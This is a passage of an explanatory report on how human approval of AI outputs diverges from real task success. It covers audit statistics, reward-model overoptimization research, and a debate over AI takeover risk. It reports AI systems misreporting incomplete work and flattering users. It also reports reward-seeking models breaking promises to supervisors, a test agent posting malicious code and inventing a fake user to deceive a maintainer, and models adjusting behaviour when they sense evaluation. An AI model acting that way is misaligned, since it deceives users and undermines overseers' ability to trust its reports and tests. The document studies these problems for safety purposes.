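With a = 15% and b = 10%, an observed rate of 30% gives a corrected rate of (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 20%. The margin of error for 150 cases grows from 7.3 to about 10 points, even if the operator knows a and b exactly. Reducing the reviewer's mistakes can therefore help more than auditing another 250 cases.

Random audits are poor at finding rare failures. If a random sample of 150 cases contains no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Anthropic's classifier flagged severe reality distortion potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude, so a random sample of 150 would have about an 11% chance of including at least one. To find failures that rare, an operator has to search all the conversations automatically and have people check what the search flags.

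## How large the gap gets and what makes it grow

In the cases so far, the gap between approval and success ranged from none to a complete reversal. The table gives a main result from each case.

| Case | Measure | Result | Compared with | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's feed in 2023 | Whether readers wanted the political tweets they got | −0.18 SD | Chronological feed | Engagement overstated what people wanted |
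| French job recommendations | Estimated hires from the ranking that won the most applications | About 9% fewer | Best ranking for hires | Approval slightly overstated success |
| American software company's support staff | Share of chats resolved, and customer satisfaction | No significant change in either | Staff without AI | No gap |
| Alibaba's support staff | Customer ratings out of 5 | +0.04 | Repeat contacts, with no significant change | Approval rose alone |
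| Simulated customer service | Failure rate among satisfied conversations | 57.5% | 57.3% of all conversations | Approval carried no information |
| Voice assistants | Correlation between models' average satisfaction and task progress | 0.87 | 1 for perfect agreement | Approval tracked success |
| Programs from a model trained on simple tests | Human approval | +14.3 points | Correctness, which barely rose | Approval rose alone |
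| Sycophantic advice | Rated quality | 9% to 15% higher | Willingness to repair the relationship, 10% to 28% lower | Approval rose and the outcome got worse |
| Coding agents' file reviews | Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.4% | 0% if every report were accurate | Reports overstated success |
| Experienced programmers in early 2025 | Change in time per task with AI | +19% | Their own estimate, −20% | Approval overstated success |
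| Maintainers judging AI patches | Adjusted approval | About 24 points lower | Automated tests | Approval was stricter |

### Why the figures can't be averaged

The results use different units, and even the percentages have different denominators. The 57.5% is a share of satisfied conversations, and the 80.4% is a share of failed reviews.

Researchers also tend to look for the gap where they expect to find it. Smyth and colleagues tested tasks on a model until they found some that produced overclaiming, and Bodhwani and colleagues included agents they had deliberately hampered. Nobody has drawn a random sample of deployed AI systems and measured the gap in each.

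A fairer comparison is how often a randomly chosen success is rated higher than a randomly chosen failure, because this doesn't depend on how often the system fails. Random ratings would give 50%. The figure was 44% for the human raters in Bodhwani and colleagues' experiment. For Li and colleagues' simulated users, it was 62% before they saw the outcome and 76% after. The tasks and raters still differed, so these figures show only that the usefulness of ratings varies a great deal.

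### Picking the candidate people like best

Selecting for approval can widen the gap even when nobody intends to mislead anyone. Suppose that

approval = success + appeal

where appeal is everything that makes people like an output apart from whether it did the task. Success and appeal are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). An operator generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest approval.

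The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. An operator who could see success directly would therefore gain 2.51. An operator who sees only approval gains

expected success = 2.51 × s² / √(s² + a²)

where s and a are the standard deviations of success and appeal. If both are 1, the gain is 2.51/√2, or 1.77. If appeal varies three times as much as success, it is 2.51/√10, or 0.79. In that case appeal has nine times the variance of success, so only a tenth of the winner's advantage in approval comes from success.

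The next table varies the number of candidates. Its last column adds a rare kind of failure to the equal-variation case.

| Candidates | Chosen by success | Chosen by approval, equal variation | Chosen by approval, appeal varies three times as much | Equal variation, plus rare appealing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 | −0.42 |

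Without the rare failures, the operator still benefits from choosing among more candidates because success keeps rising, but the gap between approval and success grows too. With equal variation, the candidate with the highest approval score out of 100 is 3.55 above average on approval and only 1.77 above average on success.

Success falls outright only if appeal comes at its expense. One possibility is that more appealing candidates are generally worse. If r is the correlation between success and appeal, and s and a measure how much each varies, selecting by approval lowers success whenever r is below −s/a. When appeal varies three times as much as success, any correlation below −1/3 lowers success, but when the two vary equally, no correlation is negative enough to do so.

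Success can also rise at first and then fall, as in the last column, where one candidate in 1,000 is a failure that people love, with an approval score of 10 and a success score of −2. The chance that a set includes such a candidate is 1% for ten candidates and 63% for 1,000. When one is present, it almost always gets picked. An operator who tested the method on ten candidates would see it work and could badly misjudge the results with 1,000.

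### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses that the larger model had labelled. They then optimised language models for the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold reward.

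They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far each method had moved the outputs from those of the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is its square root, these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

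best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the initial gain and β reflects how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the method and on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives a gold reward of 0.90 for the best of 10 responses, a peak of 1.25 for the best of about 1,400, and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

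The smaller reward models' scores kept rising after the gold reward peaked. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance.

Gao and colleagues note that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, for the same reason that success never falls in the simple selection model. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding longer answers after the extra length stops helping.

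The gold model stood in for human raters, so the experiment measured the gap between predicted and actual approval, not the gap between approval and task success. A developer could discover this kind of decline by showing the new outputs to people, but that would not have worked in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The two gaps can add up, because a reward model can mispredict what raters like, and raters can like wrong answers.

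*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that too much training on a flawed score will eventually lower quality. The selection model shows that this holds only under a further condition, since some flaws waste effort without lowering quality.

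Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which Gao's formulas don't include explicitly. They proved that, under a simplified model of normally distributed rewards, the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit the reward model's mistakes. More data helps slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

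Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and much smaller reward models. For the smallest reward model, the peak gain followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). Plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But this experiment also had no human raters, so more comparisons can be expected to bring a model closer to what raters approve of, but not to correct the raters' mistakes.

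### Conditions that go with larger gaps

**Hidden outcomes** have the strongest experimental support of the conditions that widen the gap. In Liang and colleagues' study, customers of a chatbot trained on immediate ratings became less satisfied after they saw the outcome. In Li and colleagues' study, simulated users became less satisfied after they saw that a task had failed. Part of the simulated users' drop was unfair to the agent, because some had asked only for a draft or wanted to review the result first. The agent stopped correctly in those cases, but the average rating still fell to 1.86 after the users saw that the site hadn't changed.

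Missing evidence can also make people too suspicious. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged from the text alone whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to work. By majority vote, they correctly identified none of the 15 responses that had complied. Their agreement with one another was only slightly better than chance. The task was deliberately hard, and no second group saw the full record, so the study can't show how much the record would have helped.

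The evidence that **training on the approval signal** affects the gap is also experimental. Wen and colleagues and Liang and colleagues each varied the training signal and saw the gap change. Both used small models, and the dispute over Wen and colleagues' reading task leaves the size of the effect uncertain. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update fits the pattern, but the company changed several things at once.

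Most of the evidence that harder tasks widen the gap comes from comparing different tasks or studies. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, which agrees with Greenblatt's hypothesis that agents misreport most where work is hard to check. But harder tasks also fail more often, and this alone raises the share of tasks that fail but leave the user satisfied, even if users are no worse at spotting failures.

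Having less time to check answers plausibly widens the gap, but none of these studies randomly assigned raters different amounts of time. Wen and colleagues' raters spent an average of more than nine of their ten minutes on each program from the trained model, so the limit probably mattered. Yet one of the two reward models for the reading task was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and using it to train the model still led raters to accept many more wrong answers. Giving raters more time when collecting training data therefore may not be enough to prevent the problem.

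These conditions often occur together, so comparisons between studies can't separate their effects. For example, a large software project is hard to build and slow to review, and its faults may not appear for months.

### Whether checks can keep up

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the problem could end in catastrophe. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, in which AI systems would be in charge and people couldn't stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that his estimate for the next year alone was about 10%.

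*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the argument that training gives models an incentive to get high scores, which isn't the same as teaching them to help people. More capable models can find more ways to get a high score. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute that posted malicious code on GitHub, then created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that the request was reasonable. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

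A controlled experiment supports part of this argument. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models do what they believe the grader rewards, even when their developers want something else. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

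| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behaviour depended much more on the grader's apparent preference. However, these versions had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied across the other tests. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

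The experiment shows that training can make a model care more about its grader, but this is far from showing that such a model would seize power. Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements that also depend on how fast AI improves and whether companies can secure it. Patel reports that he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down.

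Others expect a combination of checks and institutions to limit the damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour many kinds of defence, of which giving models the right goals is only one. They call for reformed institutions and a society that can withstand failures. They expect AI to improve quickly but to transform society no faster than people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, sets out an earlier version of this position and rejects the view of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

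Some evidence supports their view. Rewarding correct answers raised correctness in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and Yang and colleagues' detector found most of the false claims in coding agents' reports. Expert review can work where no automatic check exists. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

The same essay describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. This weakens the case for relying on automatic checks, because operators most need another way to find failures in open-ended work. Jake Taylor, who runs Axiomatic AI, wants public, standardised tests that include formal reasoning checks, and the company may benefit from demand for such tools. But Taylor (2026) also argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to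 check AI is falling behind what AI can do.

Automatic checks also don't remove the incentive that worries Christiano. The grader in the o3 documents was automatic, and a model that aims to satisfy a check will do good work only to the extent that the check is complete. OpenAI's audits found faulty tests even in widely used coding benchmarks. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders to help, but only for the next few generations of models.

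The two sides therefore agree that better checks are useful now but disagree about how long they will be enough. Repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment on each new model, before and after its safety training, would give some evidence on this. The case for containment would be stronger if safety training reliably removed the preference for the grader. If the preference survived and grew with each generation, good results on safety tests would become harder to trust, because a model that acts to satisfy its grader would also do well on them.
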